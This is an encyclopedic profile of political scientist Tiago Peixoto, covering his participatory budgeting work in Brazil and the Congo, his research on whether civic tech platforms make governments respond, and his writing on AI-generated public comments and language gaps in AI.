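# Tiago Peixoto: career, research on citizen participation, and writing on AI

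## Training, career and the Democracy Spot blog

Tiago Carneiro Peixoto is a Brazilian political scientist who studies what happens when citizens use technology to speak to governments, above all whether governments respond. He has worked at the World Bank since 2010 and is now its focal point on artificial intelligence and digital services for the Western Balkans and Europe. He also writes Democracy Spot, a blog on citizen participation.

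Much of Peixoto's early work was on participatory budgeting, in which residents propose or vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, made this city policy in 1989, as Olívio Dutra, then the mayor, recalls in the preface to Dias's *Hope for Democracy* (2014), a collection of essays on the practice around the world. Peixoto's definition, in *Posts By Tiago Peixoto* on GovLoop, a website for people who work in government, also includes monitoring how the money is spent. It covers schemes in which residents make the decision as well as those in which they only have a voice while officials draft the budget.

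E-participation means taking part in public decisions through digital channels such as websites, phones or text messages. Civic tech means digital tools for citizen engagement, from reporting potholes to petitioning or helping to draft laws. Government responsiveness is how far public bodies act on what citizens ask for, rather than just acknowledge it. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Peixoto told CitizenLab, a company that makes participation software, that the reason for the lottery is to produce a "microcosm" of the population that the decision will affect.

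### Education and early posts

Peixoto earned his first degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas) in Brazil. Some accounts say he trained in law. The entry *Tiago Peixoto has a position (Policy Specialist) at The World Bank Group* in LittleSis, a public database of ties between people and organisations, lists a BA in International Relations and no law degree. It does not name the university.

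He also holds a master's from Sciences Po in Paris, and a master's and a doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence. His World Bank staff profile, *Tiago Carneiro Peixoto*, lists the Paris subject as the sociology of organisations and the Florence subject as political and social sciences. The Open Government Partnership's *Tiago Carneiro Peixoto* lists the Paris degree as "Organized Collective Action".

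Before 2010 he managed projects and consulted for the European Commission, the OECD and the United Nations. Open Government Partnership also lists work for the Bertelsmann Foundation and the Brazilian and British governments, and LittleSis lists work for Brazil's House of Representatives and the state legislature of Minas Gerais.

His academic base in this period was the e-Democracy Centre in Zurich, but biographies disagree about his title there. Open Government Partnership describes him as a former research coordinator, and the 2014 biographical note in Dias's book also gives his title as research coordinator. OGRX, an online research library, lists him as research director in *Tiago Peixoto*. The note in Dias's book describes the centre as a joint venture of the European University Institute, the University of Zurich and the Oxford Internet Institute. None of the three biographies dates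 the post, but the 2014 note still uses the present tense, four years after he joined the Bank.

### Ipatinga and Belo Horizonte

In 2005 Peixoto helped coordinate an experiment in the Brazilian city of Ipatinga under e-AGORA, a project the European Commission co-financed. Since 2001 the city had let residents suggest public works over the internet, but they still had to attend a meeting to vote on them. The telephone was a way to reach people the website missed. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, the aim was to bring the information on the internet to the poorest and most excluded residents.

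Peixoto describes the set-up in a post, *Multi-channel citizen engagement*. In four of the city's nine districts, residents could ring a free number to say which works they wanted. People who had registered on the budget website received a total of 2,950 text messages urging them to state their preferences and attend the meetings. An automated system also rang landlines with a recorded invitation from the mayor, followed by the date and place of the district's meeting. In about 97% of the 30,817 calls, the person who picked up stayed on the line until the end of the mayor's message.

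Attendance rose 14.7% from the previous year in the four districts and fell 16.1% in the other five. More than half of the people at the meetings said the mayor's call was the main reason they came. Among those who had proposed a project beforehand, 48.2% had used the internet or the free phone number.

The gap between the two groups of districts is wide, but it does not show how much the mayor's voice contributed. The city introduced the free number, the texts and the calls together, during an intense campaign on television, radio and in newspapers. Peixoto does not explain how the city picked the four districts, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with. He calls the evaluation external, but the e-Democracy Centre led it, and he held a research post there at some stage.

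He concluded from the case that technology could bring people to meetings in person. Most discussion of digital tools in budgeting had dealt with publishing information, hosting debate or counting votes, whereas in Ipatinga the phone drew people to a face-to-face assembly where the final vote took place. He left it to future research to determine whether suggesting a project online makes a person more likely to turn up later.

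Belo Horizonte, the capital of Minas Gerais, went further and put the vote itself online. The city had run participatory budgeting since 1993 and added a digital version in 2006. Peixoto used the case in a working paper, *e-Participatory Budgeting* (2008), to examine the prospects and limits of digital tools in local participation. According to *PB and ICT* (2009), a summary of his posts, the city offered four public works in each of its nine districts, and participants could choose one in each district. One district's list included a sports complex, a library and a large street renovation. About 1.7 million of the city's 2.4 million residents were registered voters.

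In his GovLoop post on the Belo Horizonte case, Peixoto reports that registered electors who were outside the city cast at least 30% of the votes, and he infers that nearly a third of the voters would probably not have taken part without the internet. This inference goes slightly beyond the evidence. Each voter could cast up to nine votes, one per district, so the share of votes is not quite the share of voters, and some people who voted while away might have voted at home if they had needed to.

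The city kept its older, face-to-face budgeting alongside the online vote. Peixoto approved of this because meetings build community ties that a website cannot easily reproduce. Participation in the online process fell in later editions. Coleman and Sampaio's *Institutionalising a Democratic Innovation* compares three of the city's online budgets to examine how the process went from novelty to routine.

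### Mobile phones and tax revenue in South Kivu

After joining the World Bank, Peixoto worked as an open-government specialist in ICT4Gov, a World Bank Institute programme that used information technology to improve governance. Its best-known project brought participatory budgeting by mobile phone to South Kivu, a province with a long history of conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the World Bank's project summary, *ICT4Gov project uses participatory budgeting and telecommunications to build transparency and accountability*, Peixoto attributed much of the local mistrust of government to money. Even when funds reached a community, he said, residents felt they had no say in spending them.

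Eight local administrations took part in the pilot. Three were urban municipalities and the others were mostly chiefdoms under customary rulers. Each local authority presented its budget and said how much was available for investment. Residents then chose priorities at public meetings and could follow the work afterward. The World Bank's *Participatory Budgeting* (2012) reports that the pilot produced 54 classrooms and a repaired bridge in Luhwinja, a health centre in Bagira, market toilets and drinking water in Ibanda, and sports courts in Kadutu on a lot that some residents had been using as a dump.

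The World Bank's *Mobile-Enhanced Participatory Budgeting in the DRC* lists four uses of phones. Texts announced the next assembly to every phone within range of a given mast. Residents could also vote by text, receive the result by text, and text back their views on the chosen projects. The programme sent more than 250,000 messages.

That figure counts messages, so it shows little about how many people took part because of them. In a chapter of *Hope for Democracy*, Emmy Mbera and Giovanni Allegretti found that the text-message experiment covered only the three urban municipalities and that its rushed start left no reliable statistics on what the messages added. Anecdotally, some participants said a text had brought them to the meeting. Ibanda residents cast 533 votes by text message on the 2013 budget. Public toilets came first with almost 40%, followed by drinking water with 29%.

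Mbera and Allegretti were also interested in that vote because a text message is more private than a show of hands in front of officials, which is how most assemblies decided. In Bagira, more than half of the chosen investment went to public offices, even though people were short of schools and clinics. Mbera and Allegretti suspected that the officials running the meetings had steered the outcome, and they saw "completely different priorities" in the Ibanda result. Their own figures show a less clear difference, because Ibanda's open meetings had already put over 60% of investment into water and sanitation, the heading that covers toilets and drinking water.

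The World Bank reported in its ICT4Gov project summary that local tax collection had risen up to twentyfold in some places, and this became the project's most widely repeated claim. The Bank also cited preliminary findings from an external evaluation that people paid more willingly once they could connect taxes with services. If true, this would be a strong argument for participation in poor states, since the process would help to pay for itself.

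The evidence for it is weak. The World Bank Institute's general evaluation at the end of 2011 had to rely on data from the participating administrations, and Mbera and Allegretti did not regard that data as neutral. The organisers tried to compensate with a seminar in October 2011, at which more than 80 officials and civil-society representatives gave their views of the first year. By then, a fire at the Institute's offices had destroyed many of the minutes of the public meetings.

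Mbera and Allegretti assembled revenue figures for six of the eight pilots. Collection grew between 2009 and 2011 in all but one, but they estimated the 2011 figures by multiplying revenue from the first three months by four. The public meetings began only in April, so the apparent rise for 2011 comes from months before residents had voted on anything, although training and preparation were under way. Mbera and Allegretti also compared Bukavu, the provincial capital, whose three municipalities were all in the pilot, with administrations that had no participatory budgeting, and the trend was much the same in both.

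They answer that the comparison group was affected too. Its administrations had joined the provincial discussions on budgeting since 2010, and in April 2011 the province instructed all of them to involve the population in their estimates. This is a fair objection to reading the result as a failure, but it also leaves no clean comparison for inferring a success.

The change in provincial transfers is easier to see. Ibanda received 7.5 million Congolese francs in each of the first five months of 2012, compared with 4.5 million in each of January and February 2011. Transfers in those five months of 2012 reached 15% of the expected amount, up from no more than 4% in earlier years, partly because Ibanda had lowered its budget estimates. Peixoto considered more realistic budgeting a gain in itself, because municipalities had routinely inflated their budgets so much that nobody needed to discuss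 priorities.

The province made participatory budgeting official in October 2012 and provided for its gradual extension to all 27 local administrations. About a decade later, the World Bank policy note *Scaling up Citizen Engagement through Participatory Budgeting* said that the effects in Congo had "not yet been systematically assessed" and recommended randomised trials. It described the link between participatory budgeting and revenue as promising but the results as partial. Of 24 administrations in Kinshasa that had adopted the process, nine had raised their revenues, with increases ranging from 1% to over 400%.

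An experiment in Sierra Leone suggests that greater trust does not automatically bring in more tax, though South Kivu may have been different. Residents discussed priorities with neighbours and politicians in town halls held by phone, then voted for services that they later received. *Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States* reports a lasting rise in the government's perceived legitimacy but no overall effect on tax compliance. Supporters of the governing party became more willing to pay, while others became less willing.

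### Posts at the World Bank

At the Bank, Peixoto moved from projects such as South Kivu towards research, and later towards digital government more broadly. LittleSis lists him as a policy specialist from 2013. He later led the Digital Engagement Evaluation Team, which, according to OGRX, coordinated research on how technology affects participation, transparency, accountability and government responsiveness. His studies with Jonathan Fox, Micah Sifry, Fredrik Sjoberg and Jonathan Mellon belong to this part of his career. He was also on the faculty of the Governance Lab at New York University.

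By 2019, when he and the technologist Tom Steinberg co-wrote a World Bank report on emerging technology and citizen engagement, he was a senior public sector specialist. He later worked from Maputo, Mozambique, where People Powered's *Tiago C. Peixoto* lists him as a senior governance specialist. His work in the country included lending for digital identity. In 2024 he was coordinating digital government services for the Western Balkans and the EU, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Tiago C. Peixoto*. He is a Senior Digital Specialist at the Bank, and his brief now explicitly includes artificial intelligence. He is also a visiting professor at the University of Southampton's Centre for Democratic Futures, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tiago C. Peixoto*.

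TechCrunch named him one of the 20 most innovative people in democracy, and Apolitical named him one of the 100 most influential people in digital government. In 2017 he and his co-authors won the American Society for Public Administration's Louis Brownlow Award for the year's best article by a practitioner.

### Democracy Spot

Peixoto was blogging well before Democracy Spot existed. His introduction to participatory budgeting appeared first on The Connected Republic and then on GovLoop, where he also wrote about Belo Horizonte, Ipatinga, government transparency rankings and the budget gaps of American states. Other bloggers were summarising these posts by January 2009. Democracy Spot was running by November 2012, the date of the earliest post traced so far. He republished some of his older posts there, including the one on Ipatinga.

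Many of the entries summarise other people's research. An early one, *Myths and realities about effective civil society participation, transparency and accountability*, gives a few lines or an extract on each of several items, including a paper on donor support for participatory development, a portal for mobile-phone data and a lecture by the economist Dilip Mookherjee on local accountability in India. Later entries include long reading lists. *The haves and the have-nots* has one for 2020, along with news of two of his own World Bank studies on participation and tax, a subject he had often returned to since South Kivu. He also writes longer surveys of evidence for people who run programmes, such as the overview of participatory budgeting in *World Development Report 2016*, which cites expert estimates that up to 2,500 local governments were using it.

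Peixoto gives his opinions throughout the blog, usually informally and often to provoke. On a page of posts from around 2017, headed *NOSSAS as the New Civil Society*, he praises Nossas, a Brazilian campaigning organisation, for using online action to draw people into offline activism, and discloses that he sits on its board. On the same page, he complains about the search for a business model for civic tech and asks what would happen to elections if they needed one. He also suggests that reformers who spent years getting governments to open their data should have put some of that effort into how governments buy technology.

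On the same page, he connects his practical work with his research. Announcing an experiment on text and email reminders in a Brazilian budget vote, he returns to the mayor's recorded calls in Ipatinga. He thinks they were among the first attempts, perhaps the first, to combine technology with the methods of election turnout campaigns outside an election. More than a decade later, he notes, New Yorkers were getting personal text messages with the address of their nearest participatory budgeting polling place.

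## Studies of who takes part and when governments respond

Early researchers of civic tech mostly counted users and far less often studied what officials did with the messages they received. Peixoto set out to fill that gap in his main studies of the 2010s.

### Voice and response on 23 platforms

In *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* (2016), Peixoto and Jonathan Fox, a professor of development studies at American University, reviewed 23 digital platforms that collected people's views on public services, nearly all of them in developing countries. They call citizens' use of a platform "yelp" and an institution's willingness and capacity to respond "teeth". They rated the response as high if the agency dealt with at least half of what people sent in, medium if it dealt with 20% to 50%, and low if it dealt with less. Where they had no such figure, they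 compared the situation before and after the project with the project's goals.

Seven platforms drew a high government response, four a medium one and twelve a low one or none. Popularity was a poor guide to response, since only three of the eight platforms with more than 100,000 votes, reports or other inputs were among the seven. Huduma, in Kenya, was at the bottom of the list, and officials there resolved none of about 3,000 reports. Users of MyVoice, a Nigerian service for feedback on health care, sent 314 messages and got six replies through the system.

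The count of seven depends partly on the cutoff, since I Change My City in India qualified with 51% of complaints resolved and Por Mi Barrio in Montevideo with exactly 50%. The highest scores, 98% for Lungisa in Cape Town and 99% for Rio de Janeiro's 1746 service, came from the platforms' own websites, and Peixoto and Fox acknowledge this reliance on self-reported data. They also left out platforms with too little evidence of a response either way, so seven in 23 can't be used to estimate how often civic tech works in general.

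Government involvement was the only condition common to all seven platforms. Public bodies ran four of them, and civil society organisations ran the other three in partnership with public bodies. None of the five donor-led platforms received more than a low response. Partnership did not guarantee success, however. I Paid a Bribe, an Indian site for reporting corruption, had a formal arrangement with the authorities, but its staff described the response to the reports it passed on as "very limited".

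The better platforms also tended to feed complaints straight into the agency's system for assigning and tracking repairs. After handling complaints, EDE Este, an electricity distributor in the Dominican Republic, also asked a random sample of customers how the work had gone. It used their answers to discipline staff or pay bonuses. The company says reports of corruption fell by 70%.

Peixoto and Fox distinguish two ways in which a complaint can lead to action. In upwards accountability, senior managers use the information to discipline or direct front-line staff, and the public may never see it. In downwards accountability, citizens can see the complaints and organise around them, which makes ignoring them politically risky. Peixoto and Fox suggest that downwards accountability needs both publicity and collective action, and note that five of the seven successful platforms published the feedback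 and six involved some offline action.

Their own counts give little support to the point about publicity. Thirteen of the 16 less successful platforms also published feedback, a slightly higher share than among the successful ones. Offline action looks more promising, since at most half of the less successful platforms had it. But with so few cases, neither comparison can separate the effect of one condition from the others.

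Their main conclusion is that the platforms helped willing managers respond but rarely made unwilling ones care. The government of Punjab, in Pakistan, was willing, and made more than six million calls to people who had used public services to ask about quality and bribes. But officials often entered fake or wrong phone numbers for the people they had served, and civil service rules limited what senior managers could do to those officials.

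### U-Report and MajiVoice

*Civic Tech in the Global South* (Peixoto and Sifry, 2017) contains the review and three detailed evaluations. Co-editor Micah Sifry co-founded Civic Hall, a centre for civic tech in New York. Sjoberg and Mellon, a political scientist and a data scientist on Peixoto's World Bank team, worked on all three evaluations.

U-Report is a text-message service that UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, set up in Uganda in 2007. It polls young people every week on subjects such as schooling, safety and early marriage, and sends the results to members of parliament. About 300,000 people had registered by the time Evangelia Berdou and Claudia Abreu Lopes led an evaluation of the service. They found no systematic evidence that the polls affected policy or helped Ugandans hold their leaders to account.

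The users were also unusual in that 47% had some university education and a quarter worked for the government, according to Peixoto and Fox. Besides cost and coverage, lack of skill was a barrier, since half of the people in a household survey said they did not know how to send a text. UNICEF never meant the polls to be representative, and Peixoto and Sifry still consider them useful for tracking a fast-moving problem, such as the 2012 Ebola outbreak. But a member of parliament who took the results as the views of young Ugandans in general would be hearing mainly from the better educated.

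MajiVoice, a complaint system for Kenyan water companies, did much better. Martin Belcher and Lopes found that recorded complaints rose from about 400 a month to 4,000, the share resolved rose from 46% to 94%, and the average time to resolve one fell by half. Yet three-quarters of complainants went to an office, 21% phoned, and fewer than 3% used a text or the internet. Of the few who used the newer channels, 77% said they would have complained some other way without them.

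Technology mattered here mainly inside the companies, where staff could track each complaint through a shared system. The water regulator could also see which companies were falling behind and take legal action against them. The evaluation compares the service before and after the change, without a group of similar companies that lacked MajiVoice, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the regulator. The system counted 94% of complaints as resolved, but this is an administrative category, and only 60% of the 1,064 customers surveyed were satisfied.

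### Reminders and online votes in Rio Grande do Sul

The third evaluation in the book, led by Matt Haikin, examined participatory budgeting in Rio Grande do Sul, the southern Brazilian state whose capital is Porto Alegre. About 1.3 million people voted in June 2014, roughly 15% of the voting-age population. Each of the state's 28 regions had its own ballot. Voters could choose up to four projects from a list and up to two broader priorities, such as health or security, and the winners went into the state budget.

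Peixoto ran two studies with Sjoberg and Mellon on this vote. The first, *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment*, was a randomised trial, which gave them much firmer evidence than the mayor's phone calls in Ipatinga had. It included 43,384 people who had voted online in the previous two years and left both an email address and a phone number. The researchers randomly assigned a quarter of them to receive nothing. The rest got three emails and a text, in one of three versions: plain information about the vote, the same information with an appeal to make government work on their priorities, or a reminder that voting could win them extra tickets in a lottery.

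In the group without messages, 22.6% voted online. The messages raised this share by 4.7 percentage points on average, a large effect for emails and texts. Plain information had the largest effect, at 5.5 points, and the lottery version had the smallest, at 3.9. Because recipients were chosen at random, the messages almost certainly caused the increase. But the trial counted only online votes, so some of the increase may have come from people who would otherwise have voted at a ballot box. The trial also provides little evidence about people who had never voted online before.

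To find out whether the reminders changed what people voted for, the researchers had to link each ballot to a trial group without learning who cast it. The state's technology company attached the group label to the encrypted ballot, removed the voter's identity, and only then decrypted the choices. Peixoto and colleagues compare this to handing out ballots in different colours. Voters in all the groups supported health, infrastructure and security at similar rates and picked projects of similar cost.

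This result is weaker than the one on turnout. Only about one in six voters in the groups that received reminders voted because of them, so even a marked difference in their preferences would barely change the group's average. The researchers calculated that the trial had an 81% chance of detecting a gap of 19 percentage points between the newly mobilised and the regular voters. The gaps they estimated, of two to five points, could be real but too small for the trial to detect reliably. A large shift in the outcome is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible and could matter in a close contest.

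The second study, *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?*, compared 5.7 million votes cast offline with 1.3 million cast online. Each person could make several choices, so these votes came from about 1.06 million people who voted in person and 256,000 who voted online. Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon first used exit polls to compare the two groups, and found that online voters were more often male, under 30 and university-educated. Someone with a postgraduate degree was 39 percentage points more likely to vote online than someone with no formal education.

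Online and offline voters nevertheless made very similar choices. Across 440 project proposals, a project's share of the offline vote accounted for 84% of the variation in its share of the online vote. Online voters were no less supportive of projects that clearly aimed to redistribute money, though only 44 of the 440 did. The study used official vote counts, which avoids the common problem of people misreporting how they voted.

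Online voting did not change the general pattern of spending, but Peixoto and Sifry write in their introduction that online votes did change the final selection "in some cases". Even with a strong overall match, the winning projects could differ where the margin was narrow.

The reason such different people agreed is less clear. The three researchers think the most likely explanation is that voters knew little about the options. In a phone survey, 78% of non-voters had not heard of the process, and those who did vote favored projects that were near the top of the ballot or had longer descriptions. If they are right, part of the agreement comes from shared guesswork, and well-informed voters in a party election might be more divided. Another possibility is that the public meetings that drew up the ballot had already removed the most divisive proposals.

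Online voting seems to have brought in new people. In the 2014 exit poll, 68.7% of online voters said they would not have voted without it. Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Internet on Participation*, asked the same question in an earlier vote and estimated that the internet had raised total turnout by 8.2%. Peixoto and Sifry give 12% for 2014. All these figures depend on people's guesses about what they would have done. The researchers argue that people usually exaggerate their readiness to vote, so the estimates are, if anything, too low.

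### A repaired pothole and a second report

FixMyStreet is a British website, run by the charity mySociety, where people report potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems. The site forwards each report to the local council. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto used the site to study whether a response from government makes people more likely to take part again.

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, start from a formula that economists and political scientists had used to explain voting, and call their version the "calculus of participation":

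R = P × B − C

In the formula R = P × B − C, R is the reward from taking part, P the probability that it will make a difference, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost in time and effort. A person takes part when P × B is greater than C. If a working streetlight is worth 20 minutes of someone's time and a report takes three, reporting the fault makes sense when the chance of a repair is above 15%. In a national election, P is so close to zero that the formula wrongly predicts almost nobody will vote. It is more likely to hold for streetlight reports, which have a realistic chance of success.

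People do not know P, so they estimate it from experience. A repair raises their estimate, a report that doesn't result in one lowers it, and B and C stay roughly the same. The model therefore predicts that people whose first problem gets fixed will report again more often.

The data covered 399,364 reports by 154,957 people between 2007 and 2013. In the raw figures, 24.1% of people whose first problem was marked as fixed sent another report, compared with 13.6% of the others. This comparison is misleading because the person who reported a problem was usually also the person who marked it as fixed. Anyone who returns to the site to do that is an active user and likely to report again anyway.

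Sjoberg and colleagues dealt with this by excluding everyone who had marked their own first report as fixed. They counted a repair only if the council or another user recorded it within 35 days, and counted further reports only after that period, so that the supposed cause came before the effect. They also adjusted for the council, the date and whether the first report had a photo, a rough sign of how committed the user was. Of the people with a successful first report, 18.2% sent another, compared with 11.6% of those without one, a difference of 6.6 percentage points, or 57% in relative terms.

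This remains an association, because potholes were not chosen for repair at random. A clear, well-written report may get a quicker repair and also come from someone who tends to write many reports. The researchers tested whether some people simply report easier problems by adjusting for 187 detailed categories, and the estimate hardly changed. They could not verify that problems marked as fixed had really been fixed, and they say they cannot estimate a causal effect. Over the longer term, attaching a photo predicted the number of later reports better than having a first report fixed did, which suggests that a person's own inclination matters more than early success.

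Dipoppa and Grossman (2020), in *The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens’ Participation*, addressed the same difficulty using reports of street problems in England. They regard responsiveness as probably endogenous, meaning that it may depend on the same things that drive participation. They therefore use the timing of local elections, which an individual user's enthusiasm does not affect.

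### Unequal participation and unequal benefit

Peixoto, Mellon, Sjoberg and Hollie Russon Gilman studied data on 3.9 million people in 132 countries who had signed petitions on Change.org. Women started fewer petitions than men, but theirs were more likely to succeed, Peixoto reports in *NOSSAS as the New Civil Society*. The petitions that influenced governments were therefore closer to women's priorities than the number of women starting petitions would suggest. The study tested a version of an argument critics of civic tech often make, that if better-off people or men use a platform more, they will also gain more from it.

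The dataset is large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that women and men petition about different things, and governments find some requests easier to grant. Peixoto and Fox also note that petitions on the site did substantially better when they had an organisation behind them or more signatures.

The Change.org result became one of four cases in a paper with Mellon and Sjoberg, published in 2025. The others were the Rio Grande do Sul budget vote, FixMyStreet and Iceland's attempt to draft a constitution with online suggestions from the public. For each case, the three researchers trace the steps from who has internet access to who takes part, what participants ask for and what government does. According to their summary in *The haves and the have-nots*, inequality among participants did not lead directly to inequality in who benefited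 in any of the four cases. They conclude that a platform's design and the government's response matter as much as who uses the platform.

Four cases are enough to disprove a rule that unequal participation always brings unequal benefit, but not to show how often it does. Peixoto and his co-authors picked cases with enough data to trace the whole chain from participation to benefit, and platforms with such good records may differ from the many that keep poor ones or collapse early. The cases also measure different things. Success by gender on a petition site tells us little about income, and voting on a limited list of public works is very different from drafting a constitution.

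Rio Grande do Sul is perhaps the most reassuring case and the hardest to generalise from. Because the state favours poorer areas when it divides up the money, much of the protection for poor residents is in place before anyone votes. A city that copied the voting website without that rule could get a different result.

Peixoto and Fox had earlier described how design can exclude some people and their concerns. Complaint systems sort what people say into fixed categories, and Peixoto and Fox cite research from the Indian state of Karnataka in which those categories left out issues that mattered to poor urban women. Similarly, a system for water customers collects complaints from people whose taps have run dry but misses those who never had a connection. These examples support the 2025 paper's emphasis on design, but they also show that some platforms do pass inequality on to the outcome.

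### Tax and open data

In 2017 Peixoto announced two further studies of whether participation makes people more willing to pay tax, one of them an experiment in 50 countries. An experiment avoids the main weakness of the South Kivu figures, which had no clean comparison group, but people who are willing to pay may still not pay. In Sierra Leone, greater trust had not brought in more tax overall.

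In *Easter readings*, a 2021 Democracy Spot post, he wrote that participatory budgeting had been shown to raise tax revenues. The World Bank itself was more cautious, concluding that the link looked promising but the results were partial. Places that choose to adopt participatory budgeting may already have more capable governments, which would collect more tax anyway.

He has been much more sceptical about transparency. In 2013 he argued that open data, the release of government data for anyone to use, does not produce accountability on its own. Three years later, he and Fox drew on that article to set out what advocates tend to assume, which is that people see the information, it moves them to act together, and officials respond. Each step can fail, since people may ignore the data or have no means of organising, and officials may already know that a service is bad and have no reason to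 improve it.

Peixoto returned to the subject in *Easter readings*, after a review of ten years of research on open government found little evidence of its effects. He partly blamed early advocates who promoted transparency without asking when it works, and he called the claim that transparency leads to trust "mostly unsubstantiated". He also doubted that the review would have been so bleak if it had included participatory budgeting, which researchers do not usually label as open government.

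## AI in government and public services

Peixoto's worry about AI in government continues his work on civic tech. Citizens and companies tend to adopt new tools faster than public bodies do, and he asks who loses out during the delay.

### The predictions of 2019

Peixoto and Tom Steinberg, founder of mySociety, the charity behind FixMyStreet, wrote the World Bank report *Citizen Engagement* (2019). They interviewed about thirty people and used the interviews to make 11 predictions on subjects from AI to blockchain. They expected to be "laughably wrong on some fronts" and mainly wanted officials to notice changes early. In the abstract, titled *Emerging Digital Technologies & Citizen Participation*, they suggest that poorer countries may feel the effects more because their institutions are easier to reshape. These countries could adopt useful technology before richer ones, or "leapfrog to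 worse futures".

*11 слишком оптимистичных (и не очень) прогнозов Всемирного банка о цифровых технологиях* (Zemnukhova, 2020) lists Steinberg and Peixoto's 11 forecasts, several of which are too vague to check. For example, the forecast that countries would regulate social media in different ways was almost certain to come true. Their forecast about social scoring is a better test. They thought that rating citizens on their personal data would become the norm in many places, and that people with low scores would lose access to services. The European Union has since banned the most harmful kinds of social scoring in its AI Act. That outcome is closer to their advice than to their forecast, since one of the six measures they proposed was a public debate on the limits of scoring before anyone introduced it.

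Their predictions about automation were more accurate. They expected software to make it easier to gather citizens' requests, and bots to help activists mobilise. By 2026, campaigners were using AI to send thousands of messages to public bodies.

According to CitizenLab's summary of the report, Steinberg and Peixoto also saw a drawback to automation. If sensors find every broken streetlight, residents no longer need to report them and may lose the habit of dealing with government at all. Peixoto's FixMyStreet study makes this more plausible, since a repair nobody requested cannot encourage anyone to report again.

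The other five measures were to build digital services around users' needs, involve citizens' assemblies in making digital policy, extend the regulation of technology companies to citizen engagement, give everyone free access to basic telecommunications, and design for people whom standard services exclude. Zemnukhova found them relevant to Russia but too general. She also doubted one of the more hopeful predictions, that digital identity would lead citizens to demand more of officials and make officials more open.

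### Automated comments and automated replies

Peixoto returned to the subject of bots in a Democracy Spot post, *Underestimated effects of AI on democracy, and a gloomy scenario*, written soon after an April 2023 executive order had raised it in Washington. He feared that AI-written comments would flood public consultations and that officials would give them the same weight as comments from people. In his scenario, governments would then use bots to write the replies, leaving no humans in the exchange.

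His main evidence was a 2020 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, two political scientists at Cornell, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, and the researchers used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators. Peixoto's post mistakenly presents this as a test of communication with members of Congress.

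Legislators answered AI-written emails almost as often as those written by students, with an overall gap of about two percentage points. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health, but around four points lower for the AI-written emails on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of these emails contained mistakes that revealed they were AI-written, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father.

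A reply shows that an office took the email for a constituent's letter, or at least found it worth answering, but not that the legislator changed a vote. The experiment is also dated, since GPT-3 is several generations old and current models rarely make that kind of mistake.

Kreps and Kriner explain why the result matters with a case from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, so the manipulation was easy to spot. A language model can avoid such repetition by writing each comment afresh. Officials had also treated the effort of writing a letter as a sign that the sender cared, and language models weaken that signal.

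The executive order that Peixoto mentions did little about this. According to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 14094 (Joe Biden, 2023)*, it directed the White House office that reviews regulations to consider guidance or tools for modernising the comment process, which might cover mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. President Trump revoked it, along with many other orders, on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments, though it also describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process".

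In June 2025, the air pollution authority for Southern California considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances and received tens of thousands of emails opposing it. The Los Angeles Times found that an AI-powered platform had generated more than 20,000 of the comments, in a story carried by Phys.org as *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The board dropped the plan. The messages may have influenced its decision, but the sequence of events alone doesn't prove that. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), reported similar campaigns around energy projects and green regulations, and said some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written.

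Federal rule-making may be less exposed than Peixoto feared. Steve Balla, a specialist in regulation at George Washington University, says in Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) that agencies mainly look for new information in comments. Ten thousand fluent letters that make the same point would therefore add almost nothing. They are more dangerous where officials treat volume as a measure of public opinion, as a legislator's office or a local board might.

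Better writing may not get people what they want. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions from before and after a platform gave users an AI writing tool. Detection software classified 53.3% of the later petitions as AI-written, compared with 9.4% of the earlier ones. Human raters judged 417 of the petitions and found the later ones better written and more persuasive on average, but the later petitions did not achieve more.

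The second half of the gloomy scenario has only partly come true. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by category and sentiment. Both agencies use AI to read comments, but Public Citizen, an American consumer group, still lists answering them with AI among the things agencies could do in theory. Even so, a cheap campaign can inflate a tally of support and opposition, so an agency that relied on such a tally would lose some of the protection Balla describes.

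### Language as a digital divide

In a post called *The Hidden Risks of AI*, Peixoto adds language to the usual explanations of the digital divide, which are access to a connection, a device and the skills to use them. Developers train large language models mostly on English text, so the models contain less of the knowledge written down only in other languages. He draws two consequences, which he calls hypothetical. The systems would miss knowledge that is spread across the world's population, and speakers of less common languages would get less out of them. The gap could also widen if developers train new models on text that older ones produced.

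Peixoto, the economist Otaviano Canuto and Luke Jordan made the argument again, with more evidence, in a March 2024 policy brief, *AI and the Future of Government*. They cite tests in which models performed worse outside English, including on medical tasks, and note that speech recognition covers only a fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages. Jordan was practitioner-in-residence at MIT GOV/LAB, a governance research group, in 2021, according to the group's announcement of the brief.

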